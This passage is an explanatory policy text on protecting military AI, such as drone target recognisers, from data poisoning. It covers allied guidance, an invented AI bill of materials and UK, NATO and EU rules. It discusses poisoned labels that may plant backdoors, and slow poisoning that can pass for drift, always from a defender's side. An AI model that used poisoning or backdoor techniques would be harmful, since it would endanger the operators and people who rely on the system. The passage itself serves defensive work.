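In May 2025 the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on AI data security jointly with the FBI, the US civilian cybersecurity agency CISA, and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is voluntary and written for organisations of every kind, not specifically for weapon makers.

The agencies address three risks: bad data from suppliers, maliciously altered data, and drift, in which the world gradually stops resembling the training data. They recommend recording where each dataset came from, storing the data on protected systems, and signing every approved revision. For datasets spread over many websites, they also recommend a hash for each item to defend against the expired-domain attack that Carlini's team described.

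Drift and slow poisoning can look similar to the people monitoring a model. Suppose a recogniser's accuracy on enemy trucks falls by one percentage point a month. The enemy may have changed its camouflage, or someone may be feeding in bad labels a few at a time. The fixed test set helps to distinguish the two. If the retrained model also gets worse on these old images, new camouflage does not fully explain the decline, and someone should inspect the recent data.

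The agencies also suggest asking suppliers of data and models to certify that they know of no malicious content in what they supply. Certification takes little effort and gives the buyer a claim against a dishonest supplier. It is weak evidence of safety, because an honest supplier may not know that an intruder has poisoned its dataset.

In 2026 the NSA and allied agencies published further guidance on AI supply chains, which extends the advice from data to models, software, hardware and outside services. More may follow. According to the Congressional Research Service, another section of the fiscal 2026 act orders the NSA's director to develop guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage by hostile states.

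### An AI bill of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components of a piece of software. US guidance from 2021 calls for each component's supplier, name, version and identifier, the links between components, and who compiled the list and when. An AI bill of materials also names the models and datasets. In May 2026, CISA and its partners in the G7 group of large economies published non-binding guidance on the minimum elements of an AI bill of materials, so that buyers in different countries could expect the same basic information.

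The following bill is for an invented drone target recogniser. The field names are simplified, and the hashes are shortened to six characters.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product and supplier | Target recogniser, release 7, from a drone software firm |
| Model file | weights.safetensors, hash 7c1e40 |
| Starting model | Open-source vision model, version 3, hash a80f52; training images unknown |
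| Dataset 1 | Ministry footage, 400,000 frames, hash 9b3c11 |
| Dataset 2 | Purchased labelled footage, 60,000 frames, hash 5e77d0 |
| Software | Image-processing library 2.4; model loader 1.9 |
| Conversion | Firm rounded the weights to 8 bits; converted file has hash c2946b |
| Compiled by | The firm's release manager, 3 September 2026, with a signature |

Suppose the company that sold dataset 2 discovers that an intruder changed some of the dataset's labels. The ministry has bills of materials for 80 models and searches them for the dataset's hash, 5e77d0. Twelve models list the dataset directly. Three others list one of those twelve as their starting model, so they may have inherited a backdoor. The ministry can withdraw these 15 models the same afternoon and leave the other 65 in service. Without the bills of materials, it would have to ask every firm what it had trained on, and might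 have to withdraw all 80 models while it waited.

The search also depends on how carefully each firm filled in its bill. If a firm resized the images or used only half of them, its copy of dataset 2 has a different hash, and the search will miss it unless the bill also records the original. The bill does not show which drones carry the 15 models, so the ministry also needs its update records, such as those kept by the director in an Uptane system.

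The bill also doesn't show whether the false labels planted a backdoor, or what its trigger is. Investigators would have to find the altered labels, examine the models and probably retrain them. Nothing in the bill would have prompted a search, because the poisoned data was listed from the beginning with a correct hash and looked normal until the seller discovered the intrusion. A poisoned image used to train the open-source starting model might never be found, because the bill records those images as unknown.

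When a supplier truthfully answers "unknown", the buyer still learns where to concentrate its tests. Before accepting the recogniser, the ministry could ask the firm to try a second starting model and compare the results. A rule that penalised every blank field would encourage suppliers to guess.

### The United Kingdom, NATO and the European Union

Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. Ministry teams must follow it from a project's planning to its retirement, and each part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for AI. It binds suppliers only through their contracts. Under the British government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity, from January 2025, developers should publish hashes of the model files they release, which is close to what model signing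 provides.

JSP 936, the British defence ministry's AI directive, makes it clearer who must act than the Pentagon's guide does, because the guide only lists controls to choose from. The American act has the advantage that Congress can demand a report when the Pentagon falls behind, whereas a minister who falls behind on JSP 936 has mostly broken an internal rule.

NATO's members adopted an AI strategy in 2021 and revised it in 2024. They agreed on six principles for responsible use, including reliability and traceability, and promised to test the security of AI throughout its life. NATO does not license its members' weapons, and these commitments are political, so a country that ignored the principles would face pressure from allies but no legal penalty. The alliance could probably help most through common formats. If a Polish drone and a German ground station used the same format for their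 signed bills of materials, each army could check the other's models.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is binding law. Article 15 lists data poisoning and model poisoning among the attacks that high-risk AI systems must withstand, but article 2 exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes it. The stated reason is that national security is the responsibility of the member states. A recogniser built only for an army's drones is therefore exempt. If its maker also sells it to a police force, the act covers that use, and the maker will have to show how it protects the model from poisoning if the use counts as high-risk.

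Despite the exemption, a defence ministry can still copy article 15 into its contracts. This would be an inexpensive first step, particularly for dual-use firms that have to meet the civilian requirement anyway.

| Document | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Sections 1512 and 1533 | The Pentagon | Law |
| Section 1513 | The Pentagon now, contractors after a rule change | Law, with the contractors' duties still to come |
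| Pentagon tailoring guide | Mostly nobody; Pentagon developers in their choice of AI coding tools | Advice, partly made binding |
| NSA and allied guidance, G7 minimum elements | Nobody | Advice |
| JSP 936 | The UK Ministry of Defence | Internal directive |
| NATO's AI principles | Member governments, politically | Political commitment |
| EU AI Act | Civilian and dual-use AI | Law, with a military exemption |

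### Do the rules burden small suppliers without proving security?

In July 2026 the Pentagon suspended the second phase of the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), under which outside assessors would have certified many contractors. Small defence firms had long complained that security rules cost them a great deal and prove little. The Pentagon partly agreed, and said it would concentrate on "tangible cyber hygiene rather than administrative overhead". Contractors still have to protect defence information under their contracts, but most now assess themselves.

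The guide places a heavier burden on small firms. If a firm spent two hours documenting its decision on each of the 200 or so development controls, the work would take about 400 hours, or ten weeks of one engineer's time. A large contractor could easily absorb that, but a drone start-up with ten staff would lose a tenth of its workforce while the work was done. Some of the most useful military AI comes from firms of about that size.

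An assessor can confirm that a firm restricts access to its training data, but not that the data is sound. Similarly, SolarWinds' customers installed a compromised update that had a valid signature. CMMC has a further weakness as a model for AI rules because it was designed mainly to keep defence information secret, whereas poisoning and tampering are attacks on integrity. A firm could keep its footage confidential and still train on false labels. Congress told the Pentagon to build the new framework on CMMC where feasible, so the Pentagon will have to add a good deal to CMMC's requirements.

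But several of the known cases involved basic failures that an ordinary checklist would have covered, such as the missing logs and unrestricted access in the Army's early command network and the unchecked training files in the Plymouth boat trial. Self-assessment is a poor replacement for outside checks, since a firm that has never thought about its logs may sincerely report that they are fine.

It would be better to ask small suppliers for a few things that the buyer can verify: a signed model file, a bill of materials with dataset hashes, a preserved copy of the training data, and permission to test and attack the model. A competent firm could automate most of this. The buyer can also take over some of the work. When suppliers train on a government platform, as many Ukrainian firms do, the ministry handles access control, logging and storage for all of them, and the guide already allows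 a model to inherit controls from the underlying system. The ministry then has to secure that platform very well, because an intruder could reach every supplier's model.
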